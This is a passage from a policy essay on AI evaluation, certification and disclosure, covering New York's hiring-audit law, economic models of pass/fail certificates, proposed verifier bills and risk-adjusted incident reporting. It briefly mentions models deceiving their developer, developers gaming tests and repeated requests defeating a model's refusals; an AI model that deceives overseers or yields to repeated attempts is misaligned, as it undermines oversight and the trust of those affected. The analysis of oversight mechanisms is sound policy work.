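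Cotra therefore wants outsiders to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies mostly learn about their competitors' safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could help decide the standards. Readers could also tell good evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones. She concedes that full openness is impossible, and that METR's report on the breach left out its prompts and code.

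The opposing view is that a field matures by working to imperfect standards and correcting them. Brundage and colleagues want basic audits to begin now and expect the standards to improve with experience. People who advised NIST on standards repeatedly called for speed, partly to prevent governance frameworks from fragmenting. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing law provides the mandate and framework for more rigorous evaluation. An early standard can also produce the evidence needed for a better one, because evaluators who all measure the same thing can compare results. But a premature standard can make a poor measure official. Developers will then work to raise their scores on it, and receivers will trust it more than they should.

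#### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried an early standard with Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

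Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools.

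These figures do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

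Employers also had good reason to stay silent. The fines are at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants sue for more. This may be why 96% of the ratios in the audits found for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the state comptroller judged its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

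The published ratios are also less reliable than they look, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. If the example above had another 20 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that, allowing for missing data, many of the audited tools could have ratios below four-fifths.

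Waiting for better science would not have fixed most of these problems, because the impact ratio was already familiar in employment law and auditors could calculate it. The law lacked a standard for the system. It sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies if the employer publishes the audit. The law also lacked a clear scope and effective enforcement. It did create a market for auditors and a chance to try out methods, and researchers could identify its defects because they had real audits to study, but nobody can say whether it reduced discrimination.

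The New York case suggests that reporting rules should come early, with a clear scope and a central list of results, and that pass marks should wait until a measure is known to predict harm. Cotra's argument is strong against pass marks for loss of control but much weaker against rules requiring companies to publish comparable evidence, which would supply what she says is missing. NIST's work has followed this order, since its proposed standard for public documentation reached a full draft in July while its proposed standard for testing was still an outline.

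### Public criteria and hidden questions

Evaluators have to hide test questions, but they can publish the criteria. A learner driver knows the rules of the road and how many mistakes will fail the test, but not the route. For the cyber claim, an evaluator could publish all seven decisions, the scoring rules and the types of network in the test, and hide the particular networks and their weaknesses. AISI reports that the Canadian AI safety institute recommends a similar division, in which evaluators state a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details such as datasets on biological weapons or ways to bypass safeguards.

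The White House has kept its criteria secret too. On 3 August it announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Parts of the framework may well be too sensitive to publish, but while the criteria stay secret, a customer who hears that a model passed cannot know which problems that result rules out.

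Public criteria show developers what a test leaves out, but evaluators can limit this problem by choosing areas at random from a broad published list. Receivers also need some assurance that the hidden questions match the published description, since an evaluator could announce a demanding test and then set an easy one. A second evaluator or a government institute could check the match without revealing any questions.

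## Voluntary pass/fail certification

A certificate reduces an evaluator's findings to one mark that a developer can show its customers. Certification is *coarse* if it has only a few grades, typically pass and fail, and voluntary if developers choose whether to apply. Underwriters Laboratories certifies toasters this way, and several American lawmakers want private verifiers to do something similar for AI. Customers can use the mark without reading a report, but it shows only that a system passed, not by how much. A system without a mark may have failed or may never have applied.

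### Why markets drift towards few grades

In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by publishing almost none of its findings. The model assumes that sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not, and that the certifier chooses its fee and how much to publish.

Suppose again that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Only sellers above 50 will pay that, so it earns an average of 12.5 for each seller in the market. Now suppose it gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, so the certificate contains no information about quality. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. A certified product then sells for 50, the average quality, and the certifier can charge each seller almost that much.

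Buyers of AI are far less suspicious than this, since most models have no certificate. The result is more a warning about what could happen once a law or a large group of customers makes certificates normal. In Lizzeri's model, where certifiers never lie about what they find, competition between them can lead to full disclosure. That seems to favour licensing several certifiers, but competition may make matters worse when evaluators can skew their verdicts to win business, as the credit-rating agencies did.

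Certificates can also become coarse without a monopoly. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a seller who initially knows no more than the buyers. The seller privately chooses a test, which sometimes gives no usable result, and then decides whether to disclose any result. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none.

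The table applies this to the same products, assuming that half of all tests give no usable result. Sellers disclose every pass and hide every fail.

| Pass mark | Products with a certificate | Average worth of a certified product | Price of an uncertified product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 60 | 43.3 |
| 40 | 30% | 70 | 41.4 |
| 60 | 20% | 80 | 42.5 |
| 80 | 10% | 90 | 45.6 |

Sellers get 50 on average in every row, but they can gain by secretly taking a different test from the one buyers expect. Suppose buyers expect everyone to take the hardest test, and so pay 45.6 for an uncertified product. A seller who instead takes the test with a pass mark of 40 has a 30% chance of getting 70 and a 70% chance of getting 45.6, which averages 52.9. Other sellers will do the same, and buyers will learn to expect the easier test. The gain disappears only when buyers expect the test that gives uncertified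 products their lowest price (here, the one with a pass mark of about 41). DeMarzo and colleagues call this the *minimum principle*.

The principle explains why sellers gain little from detailed grades. The price of an uncertified product depends only on the results that sellers hide. Publishing exact scores above the pass mark would leave that price at 41 and sellers' average income at 50. If a pass/fail test is cheaper, or more likely to give a usable result, sellers will choose it.

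Pass/fail certification hides how good each certified product is. With a pass mark of 40, certified products are worth 70 on average, but only a third are worth at least 80. A buyer who needs at least 80 can't tell which ones those are, and must reject them all, risk buying an inadequate one or pay for another test. AI customers' needs differ at least this much. A bookshop that wants a model to recommend novels can accept faults that would be intolerable in a model that controls a hospital's drug pumps.

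The pass mark is also too low. A product that scores 42 sells for about 70, although it is barely better than the average uncertified product. In this example, raising the pass mark to about 62 would move such products into the uncertified group and bring prices as close as possible to true quality, measured by squared error. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore see a role for a regulator that imposes a minimum standard. When testing costs vary between sellers, a higher standard also leads fewer of them to pay for tests.

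Two of their extensions are more encouraging. A monopoly certifier that charges for its test attracts fewer sellers but sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose. And if sellers have some private information, those with favorable information choose harder tests to distinguish themselves. A developer that picks a strict evaluator therefore gives customers some evidence that it is confident in its system, provided they know the evaluator is strict.

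### What a missing certificate means

Buyers cannot tell whether a product without a certificate failed or was never tested, which is the problem Dye analysed. With a pass mark of 40, they pay 41 for either, although failed products are worth 20 on average and untested ones 50. A developer that never applied, perhaps because it could not afford the fee, therefore subsidises those that failed.

Voluntary entry can also distort the meaning of a pass. The first section's arithmetic assumed that safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to take the test. If they are not, the correct calculation is

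odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio × (share of safe systems that apply ÷ share of unsafe systems that apply)

The last term can be well below 1 because a developer with a good reputation may not bother to get a certificate, while one that customers distrust may need it badly. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 10% of 700 safe systems and 50% of 300 unsafe systems apply.

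| Test | Chance that a certified system is safe | Chance that an uncertified system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: passes 95% of safe and 10% of unsafe applicants | 82% | 69% |
| Lenient: passes 95% of safe and 60% of unsafe applicants | 42% | 75% |

A pass on the honest test is still useful evidence under this pattern of entry, although it is less reliable than the 96% it would otherwise be. With the lenient test, a customer would do better to avoid certified systems.

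Something like this happened with privacy seals on the web. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) examined about half a million popular websites. He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited sites and checked them for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

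The comparison is not entirely fair to TRUSTe. Its seal covered how a site handled personal data, which is not quite what SiteAdvisor measured, and the sites that want a seal are mostly commercial, with more opportunity to misbehave. But the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. He did not find the difference for the privacy seal of BBBOnline, a rival with a more demanding application process. This fits the table, in which adverse entry does the most damage when the test is weak.

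TRUSTe charged the sites it certified and relied heavily on what they reported about themselves. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual re-checks, and the company settled for $200,000. The seals had stayed on the sites, and visitors had no way to know how old the last check was.

### When fewer grades inform more people

One advantage of coarse grades is that they can encourage more sellers to take part. Asseyer and Weksler found that a less precise certificate can leave buyers better informed for this reason. In their model, a product is worth something to its owner even if it goes unsold, so a very bad exact score can make selling pointless. With a precise test, the certifier prefers the high fee described earlier, which only some sellers pay. If a regulator makes the certifier merge all the low results into one grade,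 even a product with the worst grade is worth selling, and the certifier does best with a lower fee that every seller pays. Once buyers know that every seller has a result, they take silence as a sign of a bad one, so all sellers disclose their results.

They cite similar work by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in which sellers know their own quality and must pay for a certificate. Suppose the certificate costs 10. With exact scores, as in the earlier example of costly disclosure, sellers below 20 stay out and buyers cannot tell them apart. Now suppose the certifier gives all products from 10 to 20 the same grade instead of exact scores. Buyers pay 15 for a product with that grade, which leaves the seller 5 after the fee. If only products below 10 remain uncertified, they also sell for 5, so sellers between 10 and 20 lose nothing by getting certified. Buyers can then distinguish their products from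 those below 10, which they could not do with exact scores. This works only if sellers between 10 and 20 expect one another to get certified.

This evidence supports giving less detail at the bottom of the scale. In both models, the best certificate groups the poor results together and reports the good ones exactly. An ordinary pass/fail certificate instead groups together all results above the pass mark, from barely adequate to excellent.

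Some real schemes fit the prediction about participation. Credit ratings have around 20 grades, and only about half of American municipal bonds have one. Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, has three outcomes (uncertified, certified and "Most Efficient"), and 96% of dishwashers on the American market carry it. The two markets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A label on 96% of dishwashers does little to help shoppers choose between them, beyond identifying the 4% without it. Near-universal certification is useful mainly if someone raises the pass mark once most products have cleared it.

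The other advantage is that people use simple grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards that showed the latest hygiene inspection result as an A, B or C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, that customers favoured cleaner restaurants more than before, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years this was among the best evidence that a simple grade could improve public health.

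*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the health result with more complete data and overturned it. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method found equally large apparent effects in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The re-analysis concerned illness and did not overturn the finding that diners respond to posted letter grades.

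Grades can also become uninformative if almost everyone gets the same one. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. Even so, restaurant grades have an advantage over a voluntary AI certificate, because inspectors visit every restaurant. If a Los Angeles restaurant had no card in its window, the owner might have been hiding a B or a C, but the kitchen had still been inspected.

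### Licensed verifiers in American law

Since 2025, US legislators have considered several ways to license or approve independent verification organizations (IVOs) for AI. The most important differences here are whether participation is voluntary for developers and what they gain by passing.

| | Is it voluntary? | Who chooses and pays the verifier? | What does a pass earn the developer in court? | What becomes public? |
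|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 (failed) | Yes | The developer | A shield from tort liability | Under the 2025 text, aggregated results in an annual report to the state |
| Connecticut's pilot (law, starts October 2027) | Yes | The developer chooses; the law does not specify who pays | Evidence in private suits over injury or property damage | Participation must be "transparent to the public", with no express duty to publish failures |
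| FRONTIER Act (pending in the House) | No, for the very largest developers | The developer retains the verifier | No special protection | A summary and a redacted report, including deficiencies |

Under California's SB 813, a developer that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general could have gained protection from lawsuits over harm its AI caused. Of the three schemes in the table, this one came closest to a purely voluntary certificate and offered the largest reward for passing. The bill failed, but Weil expects similar bills to return.

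Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer-protection department to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of each risk is acceptable, how to measure it and what target a model must reach. The department can reject a weak proposal, but the approved IVOs could still define acceptable risk differently, and a developer may choose whichever IVO suits it best.

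The legislature had passed an earlier version shortly before, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the replacement as substantially similar, but the replacement changes who sets the minimum standards. Under the earlier version, the department and each IVO would have signed a memorandum fixing the programme's scope and minimum standards, whereas under the final version each IVO establishes and maintains the minimum standards itself.

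Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, describes the rewards as a trusted seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in litigation. But a developer can present its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk the verification covered. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. The provision also does not apply to a developer that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

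These limits are sensible, but the law is still one-sided because it provides for evidence that a model passed and has no similar provision for evidence that it failed. IVOs must share data with the department and report to it every year, so the state may learn about failures, but a customer might not, and neither might a plaintiff who doesn't know to ask.

The pilot also has little time to produce evidence, because the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. By then the department should know how many companies took part and whether they met their targets, but few lawsuits in which a verification matters will have finished.

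The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a developer to retain a licensed IVO if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July.

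The proposed reporting rules resemble a regular audit more than a pass/fail certificate. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each type of redaction. A new under secretary of commerce could review any redactions that seemed too broad, and could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as inspectors re-check auditors' work.

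The standard is vague. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about that, and a very useful model could meet the standard and still be quite dangerous. The bill leaves the methods to the IVOs and the minimum requirements to later regulations.

The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill calls for rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding sources, but it does not have anyone else assign or pay IVOs. It forbids any payment that depends on the result of a separate annual audit, which checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. It has no equally explicit ban for IVOs, so the later rules would have to add one.

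Supporters such as Fathom rely on the threat that an IVO could lose its licence. Under the bill, this would happen if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient fix and been ignored by the developer. An IVO would therefore be safer reporting a problem than overlooking it, but it might also list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make its serious warnings harder to notice.

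In return, IVOs would get almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury that an IVO had caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Small evaluators may need some protection to stay in the field, but this immunity removes the threat of liability for ordinary negligence and leaves the licence as the main check on IVOs.

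The act would also override some state laws, including Illinois's audit requirement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could no longer impose their own requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot might survive because participation is voluntary.

*Anthropic's bill.* Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* recounts that Anthropic's published policy framework called for independent evaluators, supported by standards, licensing and pooled funding, and for safeguards against developers shopping between them. The draft bill that the company circulated in Congress was weaker. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and that Anthropic planned to revise it after safety advocates objected. The lack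 of licensing matters if developers choose their own evaluators, because a lenient evaluator would have no licence to lose and its leniency might attract clients. Pooled funding, which the framework supported, would reduce that danger, so the revised bill should be judged partly on who pays evaluators and who assigns them.

### Protection in court as a reward for passing

Supporters of legal protection have a reasonable case. A voluntary scheme is useless if nobody enters it, and protection gives developers a reason to open their records to an outsider and fix what the outsider finds. A developer that followed expert advice has also behaved more carefully than one that didn't, and a jury ought to know that.

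Protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developers who least deserve it. In the earlier example, a pass is worth $10 million in sales and costs $1 million to obtain for a safe system but $40 million for an unsafe one, because its developer has to game the test. Only safe systems pass. If developers also risk a $1 billion lawsuit that they would lose, and the chance of this is 1% for a safe system and 10% for an unsafe one, their expected damages are $10 million and $100 million respectively.

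| Effect of a pass in court | Value of a pass to a safe developer | Value of a pass to an unsafe developer | Is gaming the test worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Cuts expected damages by a fifth | $12 million | $30 million | No |
| Removes liability | $20 million | $110 million | Yes |

A full shield from damages doubles the value of a pass to the safe developer and multiplies it by eleven for the unsafe one. In this example, the same test stops separating the two developers once a pass cuts expected damages by more than 30%. The unsafe developer can also offer much more to an evaluator that might be persuaded to overlook something, and has more reason to keep trying evaluators until one passes its system.

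So legal protection makes leniency more valuable, but how much more depends on the amount of protection. Connecticut's rule resembles the middle row, because a jury can weigh the verification against other evidence and still find the developer liable. SB 813's shield was closer to the last row. That kind of protection also gives a developer less reason to keep improving a system after it has passed.

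A jury may still give a certificate too much weight. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, warns that jurors might mistake a certificate for a government guarantee. Depp opposes government licensing of AI in general, but also argues that compliance with a federal evaluation should not be an automatic defence. He points to medical devices, where the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal approval before sale barred patients from suing under state law over a device's approved design and labelling. Whether an injured patient could sue therefore depended on how the device had reached the market.

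In those patients' cases, a public agency had at least examined the device. Under a scheme like SB 813, a victim could lose the right to compensation because of a verdict from a private company that the developer chose and paid.

Courts and legislators could make the reward for certification safer without abolishing it. Courts could admit a verification only with the full report, any failed attempts and the name of whoever chose the verifier. A developer that passed after three failures would then gain little from its certificate. Legislators could reserve stronger protection for developers that did not choose their own evaluator. They should also avoid combining a shield for developers, as in SB 813, with immunity for verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act. If both applied and a verifier passed a dangerous system through simple carelessness, neither it nor the developer would owe the victims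 anything.

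## Standardised risk-adjusted disclosure

Receivers learn much more from a developer's published incident figures and test results than from a pass/fail certificate, but they may not be able to compare those figures with other developers'. One developer may record an incident whenever an AI agent deletes a file without permission, and another only when a customer complains. *Standardisation* means that every developer reports the same things, defined the same way, in a common format. *Risk adjustment* means correcting the results for differences that a developer deserves neither credit nor blame for, such as how dangerous its customers' work is.

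*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that many large companies hesitate to use AI because they cannot measure its risks. Standardised disclosures would help insurers set premiums, buyers write purchasing rules and investors value companies. But an insurer that relied on unadjusted figures could easily charge the safer of two developers a higher premium.

### Two developers with different customers

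Suppose that AI agents across the industry cause 2 incidents per million hours of work in low-risk uses, such as sorting email, and 6 in high-risk uses, such as running a company's servers. These *reference rates* give the number of incidents that an average developer would have with a given mix of work:

expected incidents = 2 × millions of low-risk hours + 6 × millions of high-risk hours

Dividing a developer's actual incidents by this number gives its adjusted ratio. A ratio below 1 is better than average.

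| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk hours | 8 million | 2 million |
| High-risk hours | 2 million | 8 million |
| Incidents | 30 | 40 |
| Incidents per million hours | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected incidents | 16 + 12 = 28 | 4 + 48 = 52 |
| Adjusted ratio | 1.07 | 0.77 |

B's unadjusted rate is a third higher than A's. After adjustment, B has 23% fewer incidents than expected and A has 7% more.

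Chance could still explain the difference. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for A's ratio runs from 0.72 to 1.53, and B's from 0.55 to 1.05. Two equally good developers would differ by this much about one time in six. With four times as many hours for each developer and the same incident rates, that chance would fall below one in a hundred. A disclosure that gave the ratios without the intervals would make B's lead look more certain than it is.

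The ratios also measure partly different things, since most of A's expected incidents come from low-risk work and nearly all of B's from high-risk work. A hospital that wants an agent only for high-risk work should ask for each developer's incidents in that category.

A ratio of 1 means average, which may not be safe. If every developer's agents became twice as dangerous and someone recalculated the reference rates, all the ratios would stay the same. The reference rates should therefore stay fixed for several years. A regulator deciding whether to allow high-risk uses at all should also look at the unadjusted figures, because the public suffers all 40 of B's incidents however risky the work was.

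The formula should adjust only for conditions outside the developer's control. Agents without safeguards probably cause more incidents, but adjusting for missing safeguards would excuse developers for leaving them out.

### Heart surgeons who could choose their patients

The main warning about risk adjustment comes from American heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. These "report cards" helped patients find good surgeons and gave surgeons a reason to improve, but a surgeon could also get better figures by turning away patients who were likely to die.

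In principle, the adjustment should have made that pointless. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why it might not:

- *Surgeons know more than the formula.* Suppose the formula assigns every diabetic patient a 5% chance of dying, when half have mild diabetes and a 2% chance and half have severe diabetes and an 8% chance. An average surgeon who takes only the mild cases will have 60% fewer deaths than expected.
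- *Weak surgeons look better on easy cases.* If skill matters most with very sick patients, a poor surgeon who avoids them will have results close to a good surgeon's.
- *Bad luck can ruin a reputation.* Results vary more with very sick patients, and a surgeon may do only a small number of operations a year. A few unlucky deaths could put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list.

To measure the effect, Dranove and colleagues needed patients whom surgeons could not select. They used older people who went to hospital with a heart attack, because these patients are almost always treated where they first arrive. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, had records of nearly 1.8 million such patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years.

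After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than the trend elsewhere predicted. They had used about 4% to 5% less hospital care in the year before surgery, while heart-attack patients in general showed no decline. A heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose from about 13% by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients were also less likely to have angioplasty, an alternative treatment that opens the artery from inside.

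Sicker patients did worse as a result. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 9% for all heart-attack patients. More of them had a second heart attack. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in the other. Hospital spending on the average heart-attack patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

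Earlier studies by Hannan and colleagues and by Peterson and colleagues were more favourable, crediting New York's report cards with large improvements in survival after bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at people who had the operation, but attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. Their explanation is convincing because the benefit disappeared when they included everyone who might have needed surgery.

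The study also found a benefit, which was that the sickest heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. The data covered at most the first four years, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to retrain. With only three nearby states as the comparison group, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, although the rise in heart failure among sicker patients was significant.

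Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an elective operation. A hospital could still decline to operate on a heart-attack patient, but the patient would count in its results. California and Wisconsin published such reports, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of hospitals selecting patients there. But the evidence is weak because those reports used cruder data and California's began only in 1994.

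AI developers could select customers much as surgeons selected patients. Within the high-risk category, a developer might seek out companies with well-organised computer systems and avoid those where an agent is likely to go wrong. The equivalent remedy is to count all the work a model does, including work inside the developer's own company, instead of a sample the developer chooses. Selection may do less harm in AI than in surgery, because a very sick patient needs treatment, while a company can often do without an AI agent. But if careful developers turn down dangerous work to protect their figures, less careful ones may take it.

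### What an AI disclosure has to state

Test results need a common format as much as incident figures do, because a score can change greatly with how the evaluator runs the test. *Humanity's First Exam*, a recent benchmark from Google (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), shows this clearly. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

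The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model is right on a single try, which is what most benchmarks report. They also calculated a consistent score, the chance that the model answers every question in a family correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
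| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when it has to be right every time. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 23% of the time, but it does better because its errors cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in the consistent score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which any single test would reveal. The rest came from questions that the model sometimes got right, which a single test could easily miss.

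Consistency matters even more for safeguards, because attackers can keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, even though the model looks very safe on a single try.

A comparable disclosure should therefore state at least six things. The exam shows how much most of them can matter. The scores in the table below are consistent scores unless marked otherwise.

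| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% |
| Safeguards | Safety filters blocked some of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to harmless questions; counting those as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4% |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest |
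| Number of runs and how they count | Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on all 16 |
| Evaluator's access | An evaluator that could not test the final safeguards, as happened with GPT-5.5, cannot vouch for them |
| Uncertainty | Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 83.4%, each with a margin of about 6 points, so their order may be due to chance |

Figures from real use also need a shared definition of an incident. They must include the number of hours or conversations in which incidents could have occurred, so that readers can calculate a rate.

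Even full disclosure may leave a difference that is hard to correct for. While writing the exam, the researchers kept only questions that at least one existing model had failed. Six of the seven models they eventually used to test the questions came from Google or Anthropic. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam may be harder for those two companies' models than for OpenAI's, which took three of the top four places. Kelly and colleagues name the seven models, so readers can at least allow for this possibility.

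### What the law now requires

The European Union, California and New York all have rules on what the largest AI developers should disclose about catastrophic risks (the EU calls them "systemic"). In each case the regulator receives more information than the public.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

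California's SB 53 is mandatory, and its disclosure rules are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53's wording. The governor of New York signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

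| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The developer's safety framework; summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same as in California, with a more detailed framework |
| What the regulator gets | A nearly unredacted report with all relevant test results and how the developer obtained them | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
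| Redactions | Allowed in the public summary | Allowed, but the developer must describe and justify them | Same as in California |
| Common format for results | None, but a detailed list of contents | None | None, but the regulator may add reporting rules |

The Code comes closest to the six items above. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, what access internal and outside evaluators had, and how results differed between model versions. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An expert could learn a lot from such a report, but the public version only has to include high-level descriptions.

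In California and New York, a developer could probably comply by stating in a published summary that its tests found no unacceptable risk and that one outside evaluator took part. It would not have to report how many times it ran each test or the margin of error. New York's legislators declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary, but the act does not prescribe a standard format, though the state's new AI office has the power to write one.

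New York's incident reports will not supply reference rates either. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report on critical incidents, but it will combine the figures and remove developers' names. The act does not require developers to report hours of use. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, since most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count unless the model had also deceived its own developer.

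Both states dropped independent audits from their final laws. Amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. New York's final version omits the audits included in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. *AI Audits*, a memo from 2025, warns that receivers must now rely mostly on the developer's own documents. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing that ban depends on someone discovering that a statement is false. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, could provide some of the missing independent checks.

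### Where adjustment fails

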